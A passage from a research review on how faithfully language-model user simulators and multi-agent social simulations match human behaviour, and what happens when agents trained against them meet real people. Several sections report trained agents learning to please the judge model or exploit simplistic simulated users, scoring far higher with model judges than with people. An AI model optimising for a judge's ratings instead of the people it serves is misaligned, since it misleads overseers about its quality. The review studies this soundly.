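DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0, well below the 92.7 for people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a far stronger model than Gemini 2.0 Flash but scored 13 points lower, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Fidelity tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's models. When the researchers repeated the test on five of the simulators with a different agent, the ranking stayed mostly the same.

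As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human users' outcomes as closely as one group of people matched another, although its behaviour was among the least human. A simulator can evidently produce realistic success rates without behaving like a real customer.

### Politeness, withholding and annoyance

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and for the order number if the customer had it. The human participant typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273", gave further details only when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered every part of the question in complete sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Customers generally leave it to the agent to find out what it needs to know, and an agent gets little practice at this with a partner that volunteers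 everything.

In another task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent found the wrong booking. The person playing the customer twice wrote "Wrong reservation". When the agent told GPT-4o, playing the same customer, that its booking was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that trip anyway. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its request in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Simulators also generally used less accusatory language than people did.

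The simulated users also erred in ways other than being too compliant. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were perfectly clear. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users, hardly ever expressed uncertainty and used phrases such as "definitely" about ten times as often as people did.

Other comparisons found similar differences. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that the default simulator in a newer version of τ-bench was polite in 50% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Across 19 such features, its behaviour overlapped with people's by 56% on average. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), real users were more direct and emotional than simulated ones, particularly about failed deliveries, while the models hedged and took more care to save face.

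However, a difference in style is not necessarily a difference in norms. For example, the style score in the User-Sim Index includes dashes, which GPT-5-mini used in 59% of its messages on a subset of the tasks and people used in 1.7% of theirs. Expecting dashes does an agent no harm. It is harder to tell whether politeness is a matter of style or of norms. People may think "please" is wasted on a program, while the simulators follow the norms for talking to a human clerk. Nobody in the study talked to a human clerk, so the results can't show whether this explanation is right.

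Annoyance matters most for the circularity argument because it is a sanction. A customer who complains about having to answer the same question twice gives the agent a chance to learn. But annoyance is also measured least well. Zhou and colleagues searched all of a customer's messages for certain words and phrases, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Their figures suggest that simulators complain less overall, but do not show how often a simulator fails to complain about a particular mistake.

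### Success rates and ratings

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. It did worse with the four models trained specifically to simulate users or write like people. The researchers attributed these lower completion rates to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

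Models also rated the agent more favorably than the people who had dealt with it. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human representative 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-step scale, and it was more likely to answer that it would use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A judge model like this would reward an agent for a manner that customers find robotic.

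The database check can't replace participants' opinions. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and judged a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. They may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see the database. But their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the agent's overall performance were almost the same whether or not the conversation had passed. An agent trained only on the check's result would therefore learn almost nothing about how to treat customers.

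### Whose behaviour the simulators match

All these participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) included participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria as well as the United States. It divided the Americans by age and dialect, comparing White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 members. Each person did four of 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

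The researchers first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

The study grouped the 18 tasks by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. The calibration error is the average gap across these groups between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users.

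| Users (people aged 18–34) | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) | Polite messages | Messages with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 | 17.4% | 12.8% |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 | 21.4% | 8.9% |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 | 18.7% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user | 50.0% | – | 39.2% | 18.8% |

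The simulated user was nearly twice as polite as the politest of these groups, and the groups differed far less from one another than from the simulated user. So its politeness does not simply reflect that of young White Americans, although its success rates matched theirs best.

The simulator represented AAVE speakers particularly badly. Across all ages, the calibration error was 20.3 points for them and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded with 33.4% of AAVE speakers' tasks and 52.1% of Standard American English speakers' tasks. But these gaps may have little to do with norms. The two groups used polite words about equally often, and the agent got the details of an action wrong more often with AAVE speakers, so perhaps it understood them less well. The differences in success rates between countries were not statistically significant.

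Part of the calibration error is also an artefact of the method. The researchers estimated each task's difficulty from only five simulated conversations. If the agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five, which makes the task look impossible. The agent would then succeed with people more often than the estimate predicts, even if they behaved exactly like the simulator. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, and some of that difference is probably chance. This problem should affect all groups about equally, though, so it doesn't explain the gap between dialects.

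Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, but only 40.0% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood things or followed only part of their instructions. Developers who test with simulated users mostly see the agent's own errors, and don't see how badly it copes with confused customers.

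Changing the simulator's instructions had mixed effects. When the researchers told it to limit its polite phrases, the calibration error fell for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but rose for speakers of Standard American English and Nigerians. When they gave it a local name and home city, the error fell by 7.9 points for Indians and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans.

### A deliberately bad assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Google researchers Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators react to bad service. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with a chatbot, which produced 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a chatbot designed to be unhelpful. It misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt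 at every turn. Their average frustration was 0.06 with the good chatbot and 0.16 with the bad one.

The simplest simulator had only written instructions, which included permission to quit if it felt too annoyed. *ConvApparel*, Google's blog post about the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), reports that this simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad chatbot. Two other simulators used the recorded conversations. The researchers gave one of them three similar conversations as examples before each message and trained the other on the recordings. Even when these simulators had seen only conversations with the good chatbot, they became more frustrated with the bad one and accepted fewer of its suggestions, as people did.

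The models could therefore react to bad service in a fairly human way, but permission to be annoyed was not enough to make them do so. This is the case in which a simulator has learned a norm but doesn't act on it. The improved simulators were still easy to tell from humans. A classifier trained to distinguish simulated conversations from human ones gave theirs almost no chance of being human, and one that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

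A language model also rated how frustrated the simulators were. When it rated the human conversations, its ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with the participants' own reports of their frustration. Human raters who read the same conversations did no better (0.12), although they agreed fairly well with the model. Much of people's frustration apparently doesn't show in the text, so a simulator that learns from written records can learn only the part that does.

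### People with goals of their own

The human participants were also acting. A participant who pretends to return a luggage set has lost no money and is paid to finish the conversation. Real customers probably lose patience sooner, so these studies may understate the difference between simulated and human users. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a language model also screened the conversations and removed those in which participants played their part badly or seemed to write like an AI. Removing half-hearted participants could make people look more cooperative than they are, while removing those who write like an AI would make the difference look larger.

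*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoided asking people to role-play by starting from 1,000 conversations they had with chatbots for their own purposes. Seven simulators were then given the same tasks. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that worked from a written persona averaged between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves. But the simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, whereas the people had used various chatbots, so perhaps the simulated users' feedback was more positive partly because they got better answers.

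People with real goals can also decide they don't want what the agent offers. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 ended in a payment. Chen stopped a sample of the conversations at several points and had a simulator write the parent's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the writer seemed to buying.

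Parents who never bought anything showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% of the messages the simulator wrote in their place. Where one parent wrote "Busy", the simulator asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. An agent trained with these simulated parents would come to greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

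Chen emphasises that the simulator's replies were much too keen when it stood in for parents who never bought, but nearly right for those who did. Part of that contrast is unavoidable, because the simulator is given only the conversation so far. Two parents may have had identical conversations up to the point where one writes "busy" and never buys, while the other asks the price and later buys. The simulator's replies will be the same on average for both, which is too keen for the first parent and not keen enough for the second.

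When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its errors followed exactly this pattern, and its average error almost disappeared. Chen concludes that the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other. But even a perfect simulator would make errors in these two directions if it knew nothing else about the parents. The evidence is stronger that the simulator was too keen overall without the instruction.

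Simulated users are also too much alike. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four AI models about subjects they chose, then had GPT-4o play each participant from a profile. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones, but they predicted individual judgements poorly, chose different topics, and were far more uniform. They might be good enough to find the most popular model, but an agent that practised with them would see much less variety than it would among people.

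### Simulators that argue too much

Most of the simulators in these studies run on models that are now at least one generation old. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) tested newer simulators on real conversations from WildChat. Huang chose points where the user had stated an opinion and the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed, then had the simulators write the user's next message. The table shows how often users disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on their own position.

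| User | After the assistant disagreed | After the assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did, so simulated users are not always too compliant. People pushed back mainly when the assistant contradicted them, whether or not it was right, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back mainly against factual errors. After the assistant agreed with the user, Luna objected 16.2% of the time if the shared opinion was correct and 58.1% if it was wrong.

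In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. An agent could learn to get its facts right from such a partner, but not how to disagree with someone who is mistaken and wants to be taken seriously.

Language models did all the labelling behind these figures, and the model that identified pushback found fewer than half the disagreements in a public test set. Huang also tested each Claude model on only 200 conversations. But all the models except Haiku differ so much from people in the amount of pushback that small labelling errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

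### Why simulators behave this way

Most of these researchers suspect that assistant training causes the differences between simulated and human users. Developers train a model to be helpful and clear, then ask it to play a user who may be neither. One way to check is to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with an assistant-trained version of the same model.

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) compared base models with their assistant versions across several model families and found that the assistant versions were always worse at predicting what people write to each other on Reddit. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained user simulators from both base and assistant models. Those trained from base models were better at revealing a request bit by bit, ending the conversation and writing like a person, but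 the two kinds were about equally good at staying in their role. In a preliminary experiment with one pair of models on one writing task, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found that a small base model came slightly closer to real users' behaviour than its assistant version.

Assistant training may also explain the uniformity. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the distribution of people's answers to a question, found that base models do better than assistant models when people are divided and worse when people agree.

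Jeong and colleagues found that a model's internal direction for the user role points moderately away from most assistant-like traits, such as being accommodating and cooperative. Weakening these traits by shifting a model towards the user role raised from 48% to 67% the share of conversations it would have abandoned before the real user did. But the shift hardly helped the model predict when people leave, and it matched the real user's exact stopping point in at most 5.9% of conversations.

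Together, these results make it likely that assistant training is one cause. They don't show which part of the training is responsible, because it changes a model's helpfulness, tone and variety at once. Avoiding assistant training also isn't enough to produce a good simulator. UserLM-8B, the simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue*, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, although its small size may partly explain the score.

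Missing instructions also don't fully explain the differences between simulated and human users. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that were uncertain rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

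Simulators may also have too much knowledge to imitate users well. Luna's habit of correcting its own character seems to come from a failure to set aside knowledge the character lacks. When Huang told it to use only knowledge the user had shown, it corrected its character's mistakes less often. But it still objected almost as often when the assistant wrongly contradicted the user, so excess knowledge can't be the only reason.

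## Social simulations in which every party is a model

Researchers could tell that simulated customers were too polite by comparing them with human customers. In a simulated society, models play every character. If the characters' norms drift away from people's, no human is there to object, and the conversations may still look successful.

### One writer or two

The simplest way to simulate a conversation is to have one model write all the parts, like a playwright. As Zhou, Su and colleagues showed in *Is this the real life?* (2024), this makes models seem more socially skilled than they are. They ran SOTOPIA's scenarios in three ways:

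- In script mode, one model knows both characters' goals and secrets and writes the whole conversation in one go.
- In agents mode, two models take turns, and each knows only its own character's goal and secrets.
- In mind-reader mode, two models take turns but can also see each other's goals and secrets.

GPT-4 then scored the characters from 0 to 10 on how fully they had achieved their goals. Each average covers 450 conversations generated by models that are long out of date.

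| | Agents | Mind readers | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

A model writing a script knows everything and controls both characters. Mind readers also know everything, but each controls only one character, so we can use their scores to estimate the effect of knowledge alone. With Mixtral, knowledge accounts for most of the gap between agents and scripts (0.81 of 0.91 points), but with GPT-3.5 it accounts for only about a third (0.50 of 1.49).

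The results also depended on the task. Mind readers did about as well as scripts when two strangers at a party tried to find out whether they had a friend in common, but significantly worse when the characters haggled over second-hand goods. A scriptwriter can decide that one character gives way, whereas mind readers who know each other's prices still have to settle which of them will.

Scripts also make unspoken cues look easy to interpret. In one scenario, Naomi has been driving for five hours on a road trip with her friend Lena and wants Lena to take over. In the script, Naomi yawns and Lena asks whether she is tired. The same model wrote both the yawn and the question, so it didn't have to infer what the yawn meant.

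Human readers found the scripts more natural than the agents' conversations, which were wordy and repetitive, so a developer might well train on scripts. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts and tested it in agents mode. Readers no longer clearly preferred the scripts, and the goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93.

However, training raised the share of haggling conversations that ended in a sale from 30% to 93%, close to the 94% in the scripts. GPT-4 scored the conversations higher after training, but the researchers think the agents had become more agreeable and no better at negotiating.

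In the party scenario, characters in scripts named their mutual friend on average 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for untrained agents. In one script, a man makes a little small talk and then asks a stranger whether he knows Jacob, who turns out to be a friend of both. The trained agent copied this approach without knowing who the mutual friend was. It asked about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom the stranger knew, and its scores on this task barely improved. People find out what a stranger knows by asking related questions, and scripts give agents little practice at that.

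A study's method isn't always obvious. Zhou and colleagues had to read the source code of *Generative Agents* to identify its method, and in an early version one model wrote both sides of a conversation. Simia, the newer system in which one model plays the user, the agent and the environment, may have a similar problem.

### Training on a model's ratings

Giving each character its own model stops this information leak, but the conversations still need a judge. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and then checked its ratings against people's.

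One study trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in two stages. First it imitated conversations between two GPT-4 agents. Then it talked with copies of itself and learned from the best fifth of those conversations. In both stages, GPT-4 selected the conversations by how well the characters reached their goals. For the test, each agent talked with GPT-3.5 in 14 especially hard scenarios, and GPT-4 and human raters scored the same 28 conversations.

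| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own conversations only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained in both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training raised Mistral's score by 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings, almost to GPT-4's own level, but by only 1.40 in human ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings fell from 0.76 for the untrained agent to 0.58 for the fully trained one, as one would expect if the agent had partly learned to produce what GPT-4 rates highly. But the sample is small, and in the human ratings neither the gain (*p* = 0.06) nor the remaining gap with GPT-4 (*p* = 0.21) was statistically significant.

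The human raters also thought that the trained agent broke fewer social rules. On a scale from −10 to 0, its score rose from −1.57 to −0.46 (*p* = 0.004), although GPT-4 had selected the training conversations only for reaching goals. An agent that learned only from its own conversations reached −0.89. These results fit the reply that simulated practice can bring out manners a model already has, and they are some evidence against the strong version of the circularity argument. They don't refute it, because the raters only read the conversations and no human talked to the agent.

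The partner's scores suggest that the trained agent may also have learned to give in, like the agents trained on scripts. Human raters gave GPT-3.5, the partner, 2.98 for achieving its own goal with the untrained agent and 5.55 with the fully trained one, which scored only 4.29. When GPT-4 was the agent, it scored 5.25 and its partner scored 3.64. Wang and colleagues take the partner's higher scores as a sign that more conversations end in agreement.

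Yu and colleagues later replaced the single rating with rewards for individual remarks, which also reflected the relationship between the characters and the knowledge they gained. Their agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as its partner, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role.

They argue that the agent hadn't merely learned what works with one partner or one judge. With all five partner models they tried, and according to all five judge models, it beat an agent that only imitated GPT-4o. This is a reasonable cross-simulator test, but the lead depended heavily on the partner, at 1.48 points with GPT-4o and only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

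People were also less impressed than the judge model.

| Agent | GPT-4o's rating | Human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Rewards for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Rewards for goals, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

Adding the rewards for relationship and knowledge raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 points but the human rating by only 0.09. The correlation did improve, so GPT-4o and the human raters agreed better about which of the agent's conversations were good. But a correlation ignores how generous a judge is. If GPT-4o had added two points to every conversation, the correlation would have stayed the same, yet the agent would have looked two points better than it was. (Some of the difference may have another cause, because GPT-4o's averages appear to cover 140 conversations and people rated only 28 per agent.)

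Two other changes might bother people. The agent's remarks grew to an average of 77 words, about twice the average for the agent that only imitated GPT-4o. Many people would find this tiring in a chat, though Yu and colleagues count it as a sign of richer conversation. The agent also got worse at keeping its character's secrets, perhaps because of the reward for knowledge. On a scale from −10 to 0, it scored −0.61 across all scenarios, compared with −0.09 for the imitator. Yu and colleagues left testing the agent in conversations with people to future work.

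### Groups that hardly argue

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025), Bian, Han and colleagues had eight models hold conversations in simulated chatrooms and compared these conversations with ones between pairs of crowd workers. They looked at who the characters were, how similar their messages were, how long early topics lasted, how positive the tone was and what kinds of words appeared.

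The characters the models invented were unusually successful. Professionals make up about 10% of the world's workers but between 27% and 62% of the characters, depending on the model. Farm workers and unskilled labourers make up 40% of workers but never more than 6.4% of the characters. The models probably learned this from text, since professionals account for 52% of the mentions of occupations in a large collection of books.

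The conversations were also unusually harmonious. Each message was more similar to the previous one than in human conversations, and messages became more alike over the first 30 turns. Early topics also lasted longer. In one conversation, one model mentioned a park, and the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there without suggesting anywhere else. The models were more positive than people and used fewer words of disagreement, less informal language, and fewer words about feelings and relationships. Debate questions produced the most repetitive messages.

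With a small Llama model, the tone became more positive as groups grew beyond five members. Bian and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which each character responds to messages that are already agreeable and adds to the effect. This kind of drift could easily go unnoticed in a simulation without people. All the human conversations had only two participants, so the study has no human groups of the same size for comparison.

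The study also looked for causes in two datasets that developers use to train assistants. In both, the better-rated answers were more positive and stayed closer to the question. This fits the suspicion that assistant training makes simulators too pleasant, although it is only a correlation. Two models trained for reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less positive than the others and kept less closely to the opening topic.

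The characters in these chatrooms had little reason to argue, because they had no scarce resource to divide and no decision to make. The results may not carry over to a team that has to agree on a deadline.

### Compromise without give and take

Friendly talk doesn't guarantee considerate behaviour. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested 800 agents in a game that 764 people had already played.

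In each round, a player picks one of nine places to look for food. The places farther out offer more food but a higher risk that a predator catches the player, who then loses a fixed number of points. Players first spend 120 rounds alone and then 60 with a partner. In the joint rounds, both players choose independently, the pair goes to the midpoint of their choices, and they share the doubled gains or losses equally. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold.

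On average, the agents seemed to compromise much as people do. Once they had a partner, the cautious ones moved outward and the bold ones moved back. To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of choice in which players care about their own outcome and, with weight *w*, their partner's. If *w* is 0, the partner's outcome makes no difference. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of the agents had a weight of zero or less.

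People also adjusted to their partner from round to round, moving more to close the gap when it was larger and responding to the partner's latest move. Agents reacted to the gap about a fifth as strongly (a coefficient of −0.076, compared with −0.371 for people), and the researchers detected no response from agents to the partner's latest move.

In human pairs, the bolder player gave way more, but in agent pairs the more cautious one did. Self-interest may explain much of this. Cautious agents earned an average of 7.7 points per round alone and 15.9 with a bold partner, so they gained by moving outward. Okada and colleagues note that agents were more likely to compromise when it increased their rewards.

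After each round, the players divided the credit or blame between themselves. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures. Agents did this less, so in that respect they were fairer. People who gave their partner more weight were also less self-serving in assigning responsibility. Among agents, this link was weak and disappeared once the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners. How an agent assigned responsibility was therefore a poor guide to how it would treat its partner, much as a model can describe a norm without acting on it.

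The study tested only one model, and the instructions it gave the agents may have made them stubborn, since an agent told that it enjoys risk has a reason to stay bold whatever its partner does. Still, the results make it hard to describe simulated partners as simply too agreeable. Untrained agents also usually failed to reach a deal in the haggling scenarios. A simulated colleague might be pleasant in conversation and still take little account of what the other side wants. Telling it to be less agreeable could make it argue more without making it more responsive.

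### Conventions among models

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that a population of models can also settle on conventions that nobody planned. In its naming game, two randomly paired agents each pick a name, such as F or J. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent sees the history of its own rounds but isn't told that its partner keeps changing. After enough rounds, all the agents in a population used the same name.

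The outcome was often predictable. When the choice was between Q and M, all 40 runs ended with M, and when it was between X and Y, all 40 ended with X. With F and J, 24 of the 40 runs ended with F, which could easily be chance. In some cases, the agents had a preference from the start, such as for A when given the whole alphabet, and their populations shared it. But the researchers found that a population can develop a strong preference even if its agents have none when tested alone. For example, agents might switch to M after a failed round slightly more often than to Q, and over many rounds this could lead the population to prefer M.

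Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. First, a built-in rule makes agents discard all other names after a match, so the program itself produces much of the agreement. Second, the models were trained on text about such games and may be reproducing the known result.

To test the second objection, they described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it reminded them of anything. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would end up with the same choice, though the question suggested this answer by asking how the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer can't tell whether the agents are forming a convention or acting out one described in their training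 data. They add that the same problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) answer in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the built-in rule is a standard part of the naming game and helps only pairs to agree. If two agents have settled on F and two others on J, and all four keep repeating what worked, as the models recommend, an agent from the first pair will never agree with one from the second. The advice the models recall would therefore prevent a shared convention. When the researchers asked the models how many opponents they had, the models always answered one, so they weren't recalling studies of populations.

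Recall also doesn't explain some other results. A small group of agents that always used a different name could overturn an established convention, even though the textbook strategy is to stick with the convention. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B even switched conventions without any such group.

The reply is convincing about which convention wins, because no textbook recommends M over Q, but less convincing about how the agents reach agreement at all, since they could have learned from text to change a choice that has stopped working. For an agent that is supposed to learn human norms, though, the origin of this ability matters less than the result. If the names were greetings, a developer who saw 40 separate populations agree on M could mistake a quirk of one model for a universal custom. More runs with the same model wouldn't reveal the mistake, but runs with a different model might,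 because the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model.

### The case for simulated societies

Defenders of social simulation accept many of these criticisms. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis and colleagues discuss five challenges, including a lack of diversity, a tendency to please, and "alienness", where a result looks right but comes about in an unhuman way. The agents that converged without responding to each other are an example of this. They think all five challenges can be addressed, for instance by giving models richer context or training them on social science data, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.

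This is a sensible position for research. Researchers can't start an epidemic to study panic buying, but a simulation might suggest which explanations are worth testing. If the simulation is wrong, later studies with people can correct it without much trouble. Some of the faults may also shrink as models improve. For example, o3's tone was statistically indistinguishable from that of people in one of the two human datasets Bian and colleagues used.

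Unrealistic reactions from a simulated partner do more harm in training, because the agent learns from every reaction before anyone checks whether a person would have reacted that way. A mistaken lesson stays in the agent at least until somebody tests it with people.

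## Agents trained on simulated users and tested on people

The most direct way to test the circularity argument is to train an agent with simulated users and then let people use it. Two studies did this with the same kinds of writing task and got different results. In one, people noticed no benefit from training the agent with a plain role-play simulator. In the other, such training left people more satisfied and saved them time.

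### Early dialogue systems

Researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained a flight-booking system with three statistical models of users, all based on recordings of real calls. The system had to find out and confirm where and when the caller wanted to fly. It earned 25 points for each of four details it obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, and it lost a point for every action.

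The simplest user model chose the caller's reply by looking only at the system's last move. A system trained with this model scored 129.9 when tested with it, while the best hand-written system in the recordings scored 108.2. But when tested with a more sophisticated user model, the trained system scored only 62.9. It had learned to mention a detail without asking a question, because the simple model often replied anyway. The more sophisticated model usually didn't, so the system wasted turn after turn waiting for an answer.

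All the trained systems also opened by asking for all four details at once. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that real callers would probably have misunderstood or hung up, but none of the user models accounted for this. The researchers had no human trial to confirm how callers would react.

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), Shi, Qian and colleagues built six simulators of people looking for a restaurant, trained a dialog system with each, and had 100 people try each system. Three of the simulators chose what to say next by hand-written rules, and the other three had learned to do this from recorded dialogues. In the last column of the table, a partly solved problem counts as half.

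| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six simulators | Problems solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Rules, sentences from recordings | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, template sentences | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, sentences from recordings | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
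| Learned, single network | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

A system's success with its own simulator is a poor predictor of how people will rank it. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is only 0.14. A system's average success across all six simulators predicts the human ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. These figures are rough, since there were only six systems and the human results have margins of error of five to seven points.

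The learned simulators mostly produced worse systems than the hand-written ones, although volunteers who read sample dialogues tended to prefer the learned simulators. The simulator these readers rated highest overall (4.74 out of 5) produced a system that solved only 78.1% of people's problems. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators kept to the most common paths in the recordings. They seldom asked whether anything else was on offer, for example, while the hand-written rules required this question. A simulator that sticks to typical behaviour can look very realistic and still leave the system unprepared for less typical users.

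Researchers knew about the gap. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls it the major limitation of training with simulated users. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) treats such training as a starting point, after which the system should keep learning from real people.

### One assistant and four simulators

Suh and colleagues made a similar comparison with language models, using the training loop described at the beginning. Every assistant started as the same small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and the same two judge models scored every conversation with the same rubric. Only the simulator differed:

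- The plain role-play simulator wrote all the user's messages itself, including the first.
- The second role-play simulator took over after a real user's opening message.
- The third also started from a real opening, and had a persona, such as a careless typist.
- The learned simulator started from a real opening too, but had been trained further on what users wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

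All four ran on versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model.

Training with the plain role-play simulator appeared very successful when the same simulator played the user in testing. The judges' average score rose from 68.5 out of 100 before training to 88.5 afterwards.

Then 283 people tried the assistants. Each chose a subject for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and answered a few questions to clarify what they wanted. They then wrote to two anonymous assistants at once for at least five turns. At each turn, they saw both replies side by side, picked the better one and explained why. The conversation then continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

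| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with learned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with learned simulator vs. trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The 20-point improvement in simulation produced no benefit that people could detect, though the interval is consistent with a small one. Training with the learned simulator did produce a better assistant, but not by a wide margin, since people still chose the untrained model about four times in ten.

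In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and natural, though some found it too long or too literary. They liked the other trained assistant for its complete, tidy drafts but often found it stiff. The untrained assistant did well when people wanted something short.

The human comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned simulator's more human replies, because the two simulators also differed in their opening messages. The learned simulator started from real ones and the plain role-play simulator invented its own, so some of the advantage may come from the openings. The two simulators that combined role-play with real openings would have been a fairer comparison, but Suh and colleagues tested the assistants trained with them only on a benchmark and with other simulators. Nobody knows whether people would have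 preferred those assistants to the untrained one.

### The cross-simulator test

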